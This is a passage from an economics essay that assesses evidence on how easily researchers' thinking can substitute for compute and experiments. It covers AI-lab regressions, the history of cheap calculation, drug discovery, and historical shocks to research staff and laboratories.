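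These standard errors understate the uncertainty. They allow for correlation within each company, but such errors tend to be too small with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, which raised the standard errors of the main results to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95 percent ranges are then roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for computing and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments, so the second regression does not quite rule out the 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing.

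### Why the same data give opposite answers

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff while the price of computing falls tenfold relative to wages, and its training runs and research computing both grow 100-fold. Computing per employee has then also risen 100-fold, so σ is ln 100/ln 10, or 2. The laboratory now spends ten times as much on computing relative to wages, as we would expect if computing and staff were substitutes.

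We can instead count near-frontier experiments. Each uses 100 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of them with the same staff, so its ratio of experiments to thinking did not change with the price, and σ is 0.

A compromise between the two definitions doesn't produce an intermediate σ. If useful experiments have to grow only tenfold when training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment costs the same as before, yet the laboratory runs ten times as many. No value of σ can explain a change in the mix of inputs when relative prices stay the same. Something else must have led the laboratory to expand its computing, such as new investors or the success of larger models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs accounts for much of the variation in their data.

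### The fixed ratio of research to training computing

Whitfill and Wu assume that research computing is always one third of training computing, which they consider their coarsest assumption. The figure comes from a report in The Information, a technology publication, on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development that year went to final training runs, which suggests a ratio of research to training computing closer to nine than to one third. Epoch AI also says it isn't clear what the reported categories of training and research computing mean.

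A reader of an early version of the paper estimated that its method implies only about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI, while press reports put the 2024 figure at $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error does not matter if it is a constant factor. If true research computing is always 27 times the estimate, its logarithm is higher by ln 27, which changes the regression's constant but not its slope. The factor can differ between companies because each has its own constant.

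An error that changes over time does affect the slope. In the example above, suppose the true ratio of research to training computing fell by a factor of 20 while training runs grew 100-fold. Research computing then grew only fivefold, which lowers the first σ from 2 to 0.7. The number of near-frontier experiments fell 20-fold as their price rose tenfold, which raises the second σ from 0 to 1.3. These changes reverse both conclusions. If the ratio rose instead, the first σ would be above 2 and the second would be negative.

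The fixed ratio causes a further problem for the second regression. Because K is always a third of M, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation:

$$\ln\frac{K}{T} = \ln M - \ln 3 - \ln T$$

Once the regression controls for M, only the number of staff is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training computing, laboratories had slightly more staff when computing was cheaper relative to wages. The estimate provides no separate information about experiments.

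This also weakens Whitfill and Wu's argument for the second regression. They point out that if the first regression were correct, adding training computing as a control should not change the coefficient on prices. That test requires independent data on research computing, but the control here is three times the research computing being explained.

The second regression also leaves the coefficient on ln M free, although the model requires it to equal 1 − σ. If we impose that condition and hold the number of experiments constant, σ equals the log growth of staff divided by the log growth of an experiment's price relative to wages. For example, if staff doubled every year while that relative price tripled, σ would be ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. The inputs would still be complements, but with equal cost shares research could go about 3.3 times as fast, whereas a σ of zero allows no gain.

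### Do near-frontier experiments limit progress?

Forethought disputes the argument that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it has not.

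One reply is that the number of near-frontier experiments may have fallen for the world but not for the leading laboratories. A company whose training budget rises from $1 million to $100 million per model can still run 500 trials at a thousandth of full size for half the cost of the final run. If its research budget grows in proportion to the cost of its training runs, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. But competitors usually do not share their results, so a smaller worldwide total could still slow the field.

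More thinking could also have made up for fewer experiments. Suppose σ is 0.5, cost shares start equal, the number of experiments halves and thinking grows tenfold. Research output then falls by only 5 percent. If σ were zero, it would fall by half. Forethought's history is therefore good evidence against a σ near zero but much weaker evidence against moderate complements. (Steady progress would still be surprising if ideas were getting harder to find, since output would then have to rise.)

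Larger training runs may also have produced some of the progress. Epoch AI reports that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other innovations that depend on heavy computing barely help small models or even make them worse. If such discoveries drove much of the past decade's progress, that progress may not continue once hardware stops growing and training runs stop growing with it.

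Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, has suggested a middle position in which an experiment's usefulness depends only partly on its size relative to the frontier. Experiments the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, might stay useful in some ways however large the newest models become. This seems plausible, because a small run can reveal a programming error or a bad training method but may miss an effect that appears only at large scale. Different kinds of AI research may therefore have different elasticities.

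During a software intelligence explosion, laboratories could also stop training larger models. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments too. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, these gains cancel out because better algorithms help research and training runs equally. That assumption is reasonable for a company that keeps enlarging its models, but not for one that holds their capability fixed.

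Cunningham and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental computing rises with training computing. In February 2026, Epoch AI called the bottleneck argument suggestive but said the evidence for it was shaky.

### Problems with prices

Whitfill and Wu call their robustness results "qualitatively similar", but one estimate for computing, 0.89, is below 1. They say only that they calculated computing prices differently. In the discussion of an early version, they reported the same figure after assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months, which makes computing effectively cheaper.

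That adjustment seems incomplete. If better algorithms get more out of each unit of computing, they raise its effective quantity as well as lowering its effective price. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient in the example where computing per employee grows 100-fold and its price falls to a tenth. The effective price then falls 100-fold. Adjusting only the price gives a σ of 1, but adjusting the quantity too gives ln 1,000/ln 100, or 1.5. When the unadjusted σ is above 1, the full correction moves it closer to 1 but never below. The σ of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that computing and thinking are complements.

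Wages and rental rates may also be poor measures of what the inputs really cost. Readers of the early version raised several problems:

- AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, whose value has risen enormously.
- Managers can train only so many new employees at once, so hiring can cost more than the wage.
- Partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic may supply computing on terms that differ from market rates.
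- Companies may buy chips for future products or future automated research, and not only for current experiments.

Whitfill and Wu accepted that discounts for bulk purchases and the costs of rapid growth could bias their estimates of σ, especially if those costs changed over time. A company that cannot hire fast enough will buy more computing per employee even if computing is a poor substitute for staff, which makes the first estimate too high.

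Wages may also rise because researchers become more productive. Raval avoided this problem in manufacturing by using local amenities. Whitfill and Wu similarly replaced the variation in companies' own wages with variation in local wages for skilled labor, and the results changed little. However, the test statistic for how well local wages predict the price ratio is 9.9 in the near-frontier regression, just under the customary minimum of 10. An AI boom can also raise local wages directly, in which case using them would not avoid the problem.

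### Trials and surveys

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ, like those that Cunningham and colleagues propose.

Such a trial would be more informative if it varied the total amount of computing separately from the size of the largest run. For example, two teams could have the same total, with one limited to runs a hundredth as large as the other's. If the restricted team's improvements worked just as well in a full-size model, near-frontier experiments would not be essential. Only a few organizations could carry out the full test, because checking the improvements in a full-size model requires a frontier training run.

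If the trial varies AI labor instead of human labor, its designers must count the computing that runs the AI agents as thinking. Otherwise, a team with more agents would also seem to have more experiment input.

Surveys of research managers would cost much less, but one answer cannot separate σ from the weight of computing in the production function. One informal estimate, based partly on guesses and poll questions, is that AI researchers would make progress 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing. This fits a Cobb-Douglas function with a computing weight of 0.4, but it fits a σ of 0.5 and a weight of 0.17 equally well. With a hundredth of the computing, progress would be about 6 times slower in the first case and 17.5 times slower in the second. A useful survey would therefore ask about at least two very different amounts of computing.

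In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier laboratories as future work, but the companies' own records could already help estimate σ. According to their paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a far larger change in the mix of inputs than the doubling of staff a survey might ask about. However, the AI models also improved over those months, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate σ.

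## What happened when calculation became cheap

Calculation is one kind of thinking that has already become abundant. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic for a living, and observatories, insurers and armies employed rooms full of them. Machines now do that work at almost no cost, so the history of research since then is a partial test of what abundant thinking can do.

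### How far the price fell

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) estimates that computing performance improved between one trillion and five trillion times since 1900, measured either per dollar or per unit of labor. That is an average of 30 to 35 percent a year, but nearly all of the gain came after the Second World War. In the century before the war, efficiency rose perhaps tenfold. In the published study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus put the gain since manual computing between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard of comparison. His measures of what computers could do showed much larger price declines than official statistics did.

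In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the record and took account of new types of chips and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### What each hypothesis implies

Suppose that research once spent 5 percent of its budget on calculation, and that the price of calculation then fell a trillion-fold while the budget and all other prices stayed the same. Laboratories could spend whatever they saved on other inputs. If *k* is calculation's original share of the budget and *p* is its new price as a fraction of the old one, the CES function implies that research output is multiplied by

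$$\left(k\,p^{\,1-\sigma} + 1 - k\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here σ measures substitution between calculation and everything else in research, including other kinds of thinking.

| σ | Research output, as a multiple of the original | Calculation's new share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5 percent |
| 1.1 | 258 | 45 percent |
| 2 | 50 billion | almost 100 percent |

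The 5 percent figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any small share. If calculation were even a moderately good substitute for everything else, researchers would have reorganized their work around computers, and research would have sped up enormously. That did not happen in science as a whole, so a σ well above 1 is very hard to defend.

Values of 1 and below are much harder to tell apart. The fourfold gain under Cobb-Douglas, spread over 70 years, is 2 percent a year. By the estimate quoted earlier, research effort has to grow by about 5 percent a year just to keep economic growth constant, so even that gain would have offset less than half of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The share of research budgets spent on calculation is better evidence, because under strong complementarity it should have fallen almost to zero. However, computers also run experiments, as in AI research,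 so not all of a laboratory's computing budget is spent on thinking.

### Growth did not accelerate

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change the long-run growth rate either. Many of these inventions also automated some of the work of finding new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, according to a passage from the published essay quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Taylor, 2026).

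Syverson (2026) reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its earlier rate. The slowdown began in the mid-to-late 2000s, while the cost of computation was still falling as fast as usual. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell, even in chip design, a field with excellent access to computers.

These facts are evidence against the idea that cheap calculation transforms research on its own. They don't show how much cheap calculation contributed, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. In slides from May 2026, Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If so, calculation may have sped up research a lot while ideas became harder to find at about the same pace. National income is also a rough measure of discovery. Taylor notes that the health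 gains from AI-based research could matter more for well-being than its effect on growth.

### Past automation and weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to work out how much of past growth came from automation. They divide production into tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, so any task can hold back total output, and they call each one a weak link.

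Their main result splits growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and labor do not explain:

$$g = b + s_K m$$

Here *b* is the growth that would occur if machines improved no faster than people, *m* is how much faster machines improve, and $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to capital. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, they estimate that *b* was at most −0.1 percent a year and *m* at least 3.6 percentage points. With a capital share of 0.35, these figures give the observed growth of about 1.2 percent a year, essentially all of it due to machines improving faster than people.

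They then estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero by 2023 (it was actually 42 percent), and at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Computers that only did the arithmetic of 1950 faster would have added little, because most of the benefit came from giving machines work that people used to do, such as typing and bookkeeping.

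This account of the history is plausible, but it is weak evidence about σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume rather than estimate. They take 0.3 from the meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, and argue that σ between tasks must be below the elasticity between capital and labor. The lost growth falls to 57 percent of actual growth if σ is 0.1, and rises to 134 percent if it is 0.5.

The measure of automation is even less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the explanation almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary. It also has no separate data on research, because their model treats ideas as made from the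 same goods as everything else.

Jones and Tonetti's most direct evidence from computing is the share of income that goes to computers. In private business, this share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. They regard this decline as exactly what one would expect if σ is below 1.

The computer share fell, as predicted, but by surprisingly little. Suppose computing has become 100 times cheaper relative to other things since 2000. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses, the share would have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.2 percent. The actual drop, to 3.0 percent, corresponds to a σ of about 0.92. Jones and Tonetti can explain the difference by the new tasks that computers kept taking over, which pushed their share back up. But a forecast covering several decades should count such new uses, which make substitution look much easier.

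### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. They use the formula for the research ceiling but replace the experiment share with the other tasks' share of income. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use one third, reasoning that labor receives two thirds of income and half of that pays for tasks a remote worker could do.

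| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

In his slides, Jones summarizes the software result as "we'd be just 2% richer". He presents this as a general rule that unlimited amounts of a task raise output by the task's share of the economy. The rule is a good approximation for small shares when σ is 0.5, but when σ is 0.3, the value he and Tonetti use, the gain is less than half as large.

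The calculation also leaves out any effect of software on discovery and any task that software does not already perform. In 1940, the same formula applied to the wages of human computers would have shown almost no gain from unlimited arithmetic. It would have left out all the tasks that computers took over later, which Jones and Tonetti's history suggests accounted for the larger part of the gain. The 2 percent is best understood as the immediate gain from doing today's software tasks without limit.

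### Drug discovery

Drug research is the best-known case in which cheaper calculation did not make research cheaper. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

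Over the same period, many of the field's tools became vastly better. Chemists learned to make far more molecules a year, and robots learned to test them quickly. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) reports that the cost of sequencing DNA and RNA fell faster than Moore's law and led a rapid advance in biology. Drug discovery is not a clean test of the effect of cheap calculation, however, because sequencing and several other kinds of experiment also became cheap, while trials in people did not.

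Complementarity can explain why cheaper tools saved so little, but something else must have pushed up the cost per drug. Suppose that finding a promising molecule and testing it in people once cost the same. Even if the two steps are needed in fixed proportions, making the first one free would halve the cost of a drug.

Scannell and colleagues offer several explanations:

- A new drug has to improve on older ones that still work and are now cheap. They call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since new songs would sell badly if people never tired of the old ones and could have them for free.
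- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom relax the rules afterwards.
- Companies added staff and projects without enough regard to what they got in return.
- The industry overestimated how much basic biology and mass screening would improve a molecule's chances in people.

The first explanation is a version of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Under the second, each discovery requires more experiments. The law also partly determines how far calculation can replace experiments, because a company cannot legally sell a drug on the basis of a simulation, even an accurate one. Only the last explanation is close to a claim about substitution, and it concerns the quality of the tests as much as their number. Screening a million molecules cheaply achieves little if success in the screen barely predicts success in patients.

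*Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, reported that approvals per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then began to rise. In 2024 the American regulator approved 50 new drugs, about twice the typical number in the 2000s. Cheap sequencing may explain part of the improvement, since human genetics helps companies choose which proteins to target. Companies have also moved toward rare diseases, where trials can be smaller and new drugs have fewer existing ones to compete with. If genetics is the main cause, cheap data and calculation did reduce the number of failed trials, but only after decades. If the main cause is the shift to rare diseases, the recovery is little evidence about substitution.

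### A field that calculation transformed

Lewis Fry Richardson, who published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* in 1922, spent weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. He estimated that 64,000 human computers would be needed just to keep up with the weather. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, 2015) reports that useful skill in forecasts three to ten days ahead had since improved by about one day per decade.

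Forecasters reorganized their work around calculation, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. They could do this because they had two advantages that drug developers lack. Physicists already knew the equations that govern the atmosphere, so the missing input was arithmetic. Testing also took almost no extra work, because forecasters could see each day whether the previous day's forecast was right.

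Even in weather forecasting, calculation was only one source of improvement. Satellites measured the atmosphere much better, and forecasters found better ways to combine those measurements with their models. Computing power grew exponentially while the range of useful forecasts grew by a roughly constant amount each decade, so a field can depend heavily on calculation and still get steeply diminishing returns from it.

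### Is calculation too narrow a test?

Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. His example supports the idea of weak links, but the weak links in it are other kinds of thinking. If they were the main reason that fast calculation had so little effect, an AI that also made those decisions would remove the obstacle.

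The history of calculation reveals little about σ between thinking as a whole and experiments, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that thinking consists of calculation and judgment, with a σ of 0.5 between them, and that calculation accounts for a tenth of its cost. Unlimited calculation with the same amount of judgment then raises effective thinking by only 11 percent. If thinking makes up half of research costs, research output rises by 5.3 percent when σ between thinking and experiments is 0.5, and by 5.4 percent when it is 1. That difference is too small to detect in the historical record. But if judgment and calculation both increase 100-fold, output doubles when σ is 0.5 and rises tenfold when it is 1.

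In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on whether machines take over the remaining tasks. Two scenarios both set σ at 0.3. If machines improve at their historical pace across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. (An earlier version of the paper put the 2060 gain in output at 19 percent.) If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

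Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to economists' belief in weak links. The groups also disagree about how fast automation will happen. The fast scenario in Jones's slides reaches growth of 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then.

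The price of more general machine thinking is now falling too. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, report that the price of "intelligence" from language models has dropped roughly a thousandfold. This drop may eventually provide a better test than the history of arithmetic. The closest historical equivalent is a sudden change in the number of researchers, because researchers bring judgment as well as calculation.

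## What happened when researchers or laboratories were suddenly gained or lost

Wars, persecution and fires have repeatedly changed the number of researchers or laboratories within a few years, for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. Economists find such events useful because the best universities normally have both the best people and the best equipment, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

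If the supply of laboratories is fixed and researchers cannot work without them, newcomers should add little to total output and mostly take equipment and bench time from colleagues. Economists call this crowding-out. Losing equipment should also reduce output about as much as losing people.

### What a sudden change can measure

Suppose a field spends half its budget on thinking and half on experiments, and the number of researchers changes by 10 percent while everything else stays the same. The CES function then gives these changes in output:

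| σ | Total output, 10% more researchers | Total output, 10% fewer researchers | Output per researcher, 10% more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10% | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | +4.8% | −5.3% | −4.8% |
| 1 | +4.9% | −5.1% | −4.7% |
| 2 | +4.9% | −5.1% | −4.6% |
| infinite | +5.0% | −5.0% | −4.5% |

The rows are almost identical except in the case of fixed proportions. A small shock measures the marginal effect of researchers, which is close to their cost share if the field spends its money well, but it gives very little information about σ. In these examples, σ shows up only in the slight difference between the effects of a gain and a loss, and no study of publications is precise enough to detect that difference.

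Output per researcher falls in every row, even when the inputs are perfect substitutes, because more people share the contribution of the same laboratories. A drop in established researchers' publications after newcomers arrive is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the inputs are complements. Total output that fails to rise would be better evidence, but only if the number of researchers increased and laboratories were limiting output.

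The effect economists measure also depends on how long after an influx of researchers they measure it. After one year the laboratories are the same as before, but after ten years universities may have built more.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes the best-known case of crowding-out. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and 336 of them went to the United States, which had about 29,400 active mathematicians. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

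Decades of isolation had given Soviet mathematics its own specialties. It was strong in differential and integral equations and weak in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare American mathematicians who worked in Soviet specialties with those who did not, before and after 1992. They measured each American's exposure by the correlation between that person's publication fields and those of Soviet mathematicians.

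An American with a correlation of 1 published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one with a correlation of 0. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But hardly anyone was that exposed. The average correlation among doctoral advisers was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 percent. Those who worked in Soviet specialties also became more likely to stop publishing, especially if they were early in their careers.

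Borjas and Doran used earlier career patterns to predict how many mathematics papers Americans would have published without the influx of Soviet mathematicians. They predicted 9,482 a year for 1992 to 1999. Americans actually published 8,875 a year and the émigrés 371, for a total of 9,245. The émigrés' papers had replaced other papers rather than adding to the total.

This result is less secure than its fame suggests. The same method predicted 901 papers a year from the Americans least exposed to the Soviets, but they published 1,253, so career patterns were changing for other reasons too. In a second calculation, which runs to 2008, there were 284 more papers a year than predicted, with a 95 percent range of roughly −40 to 610. The émigrés published 433 papers a year in that period, so the range is compatible both with complete crowding-out, which would mean no extra papers, and with none,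 which would mean 433.

### What was scarce in mathematics

If crowding-out did occur, a shortage of experiments cannot explain it, because mathematicians need almost no equipment, and those in the affected specialties needed even less than most. The Soviet Union had spent relatively little on fields that required experiments or equipment, which is one reason its mathematicians did so little computer science.

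University posts were scarce. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American PhD-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, and it fell at the 82 highest-ranked institutions. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help settle the Soviet arrivals, but all of them refused.

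When the number of university posts is fixed, a newcomer who gets one displaces somebody else, who may end up with a heavier teaching load or a job on Wall Street. The field then has better researchers but hardly any more of them. The amount of thinking that goes into research has barely changed, so we cannot learn from the episode what a large increase would do. AI systems do not need university posts, so this limit would not apply to them.

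Journal space may also have been scarce. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the count of published papers cannot rise much, however many theorems people prove. Readers' attention is limited too, and Borjas and Doran suggest that some reasonably good papers went unread as a result. Faster publishing or AI readers might ease both shortages.

It is harder to increase the number of open problems, and once someone has proved a theorem, a second proof is usually worth much less. But duplicated effort reduces λ in the equation for technology used earlier, and it can do so whether σ is high or low.

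The international data help separate these explanations. A problem solved in one country is solved for mathematicians everywhere, so a shortage of problems would have hurt exposed mathematicians regardless of where the émigrés settled. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés had settled, which points to competition for posts. Losses also seemed larger in countries whose mathematicians shared journals with the rest of the world, which fits a shortage of either journal space or problems. But ten countries is a small sample, and the link with émigré numbers is much weaker across all 26 countries in the study.

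New colleagues can also help. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor brought methods that nobody he knew in America could offer. American mathematicians in Soviet specialties who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the drop in highly cited work that others in those specialties suffered. The émigrés may have chosen the strongest partners, but the pattern also fits an exchange of ideas, which would make the crowding-out harder to see.

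### Chemists who fled Germany

In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Patenting stayed high into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Fixed laboratories should have caused more crowding-out in chemistry than in mathematics, because chemistry needs far more equipment, but patenting increased instead.

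The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career, and still found a substantial increase.

The gain came mainly from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, while inventors already in those fields did not become more productive. So laboratories either had room for the entrants or expanded. Inventors were also not competing for a fixed number of patents, whereas researchers may have been competing for a fixed number of journal pages.

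But a comparison between fields cannot show how much chemistry as a whole gained. Suppose two fields produce 100 patents each, and researchers who account for 13 of them move from one field to the other. The fields now produce 113 and 87, so the first is 30 percent ahead, but the total is still 200. Some of the newcomers may have moved from other parts of chemistry. The study is therefore good evidence that laboratories did not prevent growth in the fields that attracted people, but weaker evidence about chemistry's total output.

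### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933, and within about a dozen years Allied bombing had destroyed many university facilities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these two losses on research output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

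Losing people was thus four times as harmful as losing equipment. This need not contradict the prediction that the two losses are equally harmful, which holds only if the two inputs have similar cost shares. If the 4-to-1 ratio reflects their marginal effects and returns to scale are constant, people have a weight of 0.8 and physical capital a weight of 0.2. The formula for the ceiling then gives a maximum research speed of 5 times the original if σ is 0.5, 43 times if it is 0.7 and about 2 million times if it is 0.9, and the bombing data fit all three values of σ.

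Even the ratio is uncertain. The dismissed scientists included some of the best in their fields, such as the physicist Max Born, so a tenth of the staff may have done more than a tenth of the valuable thinking. Damage to buildings is also a poor measure of lost experiment input if scientists could save their instruments or borrow others. Science in the 1930s and 1940s relied much less on expensive equipment than it does now.

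The recovery shows how quickly Germany could rebuild, not whether scientists and facilities can substitute for each other. A university can replace a lecture hall in a few years, but a scientist takes much longer to train and also attracts and teaches others.

The scientists who stayed provide a test of crowding-out in reverse. With a tenth of their colleagues gone and the laboratories intact, each should have had more equipment, and under equal cost shares their output per head should have risen by about 5 percent. Borjas and Doran mention earlier work by the same economist, who found that colleagues left behind by the star scientists became no less productive, although doctoral students who lost their supervisors did suffer. Established scientists may have maintained their productivity because extra equipment made up for missing advice, or because neither mattered much to them.

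### Laboratories destroyed by accident

A more recent study of individual laboratories reaches a less reassuring conclusion about equipment. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) covers 102 fires, floods, acts of sabotage and similar events between 1980 and 2012, excluding cases in which people were hurt. It compares each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist at another institution who had a similar record, for up to 20 years after the event.

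The affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers, or about 0.6 fewer a year, and they never caught up. Department colleagues whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before. The decline was concentrated in papers that listed the laboratory head last, the usual position for whoever provides the laboratory, with no decline in papers that listed the head first. If distress or lost motivation were the main cause, first-author papers should have declined too.

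The effect depended on the type of equipment lost. The study detected no lasting decline among scientists who lost only things they could buy again, such as incubators or sequencing machines. Those who lost things they had made themselves published about 24 percent less, after weighting papers by the standing of the journal. For example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and that insurance money could not quickly replace.

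Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the lasting loss with a simple model. A scientist spends a share *i* of working time building specialized equipment K with the help of standard equipment S, and the rest of the time producing results R:

$$\dot{K} = i\,S, \qquad R = (1-i)\,A\,K^{\beta}$$

Here A is how productive the research topic is, and β is how much the specialized equipment matters. Standard equipment becomes outdated, so scientists build most of K early and use it for the rest of their careers. After a fire they must start again with older tools and fewer years left. The second formula has the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes σ between working time and specialized equipment at 1, so the model cannot be used to estimate σ.

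Specialized equipment counts here as an experiment input, although it is partly the product of past thinking. With abundant AI thinking, researchers could design a replacement instrument faster or work out which strains to breed first, but they could not make the animals reproduce faster.

Among scientists who lost only standard equipment, available from several suppliers, in a disaster, those with the oldest laboratories increased their weighted output by about 60 percent, apparently because insurers and universities replaced old machines with new ones. This group is small, and older laboratories may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that some laboratories work with outdated equipment for years. Scientists in old laboratories were also more likely to move to new topics after a loss, and they recovered better. The loss seems to have freed them from topics that had become less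 promising.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study cannot be used to estimate σ, or how easily thinking replaces equipment, because nobody knows how much experiment input the scientists lacked in the years after their losses. Many received money or replacements, and they could also work with other laboratories. Scientists whose damage came to between 1 and 10 million dollars lost only about a quarter of their weighted output, even though Baruffaldi and Gaessler put the usual value of a laboratory's equipment and materials at between 250,000 and 1 million dollars. If these scientists had been left with no experiment input, their continued output would imply that σ is above 1, because a laboratory without experiment input produces nothing in the CES function when σ is 1 or less.

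Bombing can have had a temporary effect even though fires had a lasting one. Bombing destroyed many things that universities could rebuild or buy, and Waldinger tracked whole departments, which can hire new scientists with their own equipment and projects. A laboratory head who loses 14 years of breeding work cannot replace it by rebuilding, buying or hiring.

### Money that arrives faster than capacity

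Governments can also cause a shock by changing research budgets. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, doubled from about 14 billion dollars in 1998 to about 27 billion in 2003. Universities responded by hiring researchers and building laboratories. After 2003 the budget stopped keeping up with inflation, just as the new researchers needed grants of their own. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

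The episode provides little evidence about substitution between thinking and experiments, because grants pay for both. It does show that money and capacity can grow at different rates. If a budget grows by 15 percent a year while the supply of trained people and laboratory space can grow by only 8 percent, about half of the increase goes into higher prices or remains unspent for a time. A few years later, the new capacity may be ready after the money to use it is no longer available.

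Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out two further problems with using grants to measure the value of equipment. Scientists who miss out on a grant can often find other money, and those who win one may spend it on staff. A cleaner experiment would restrict what the grant can buy.

### The size of the shocks

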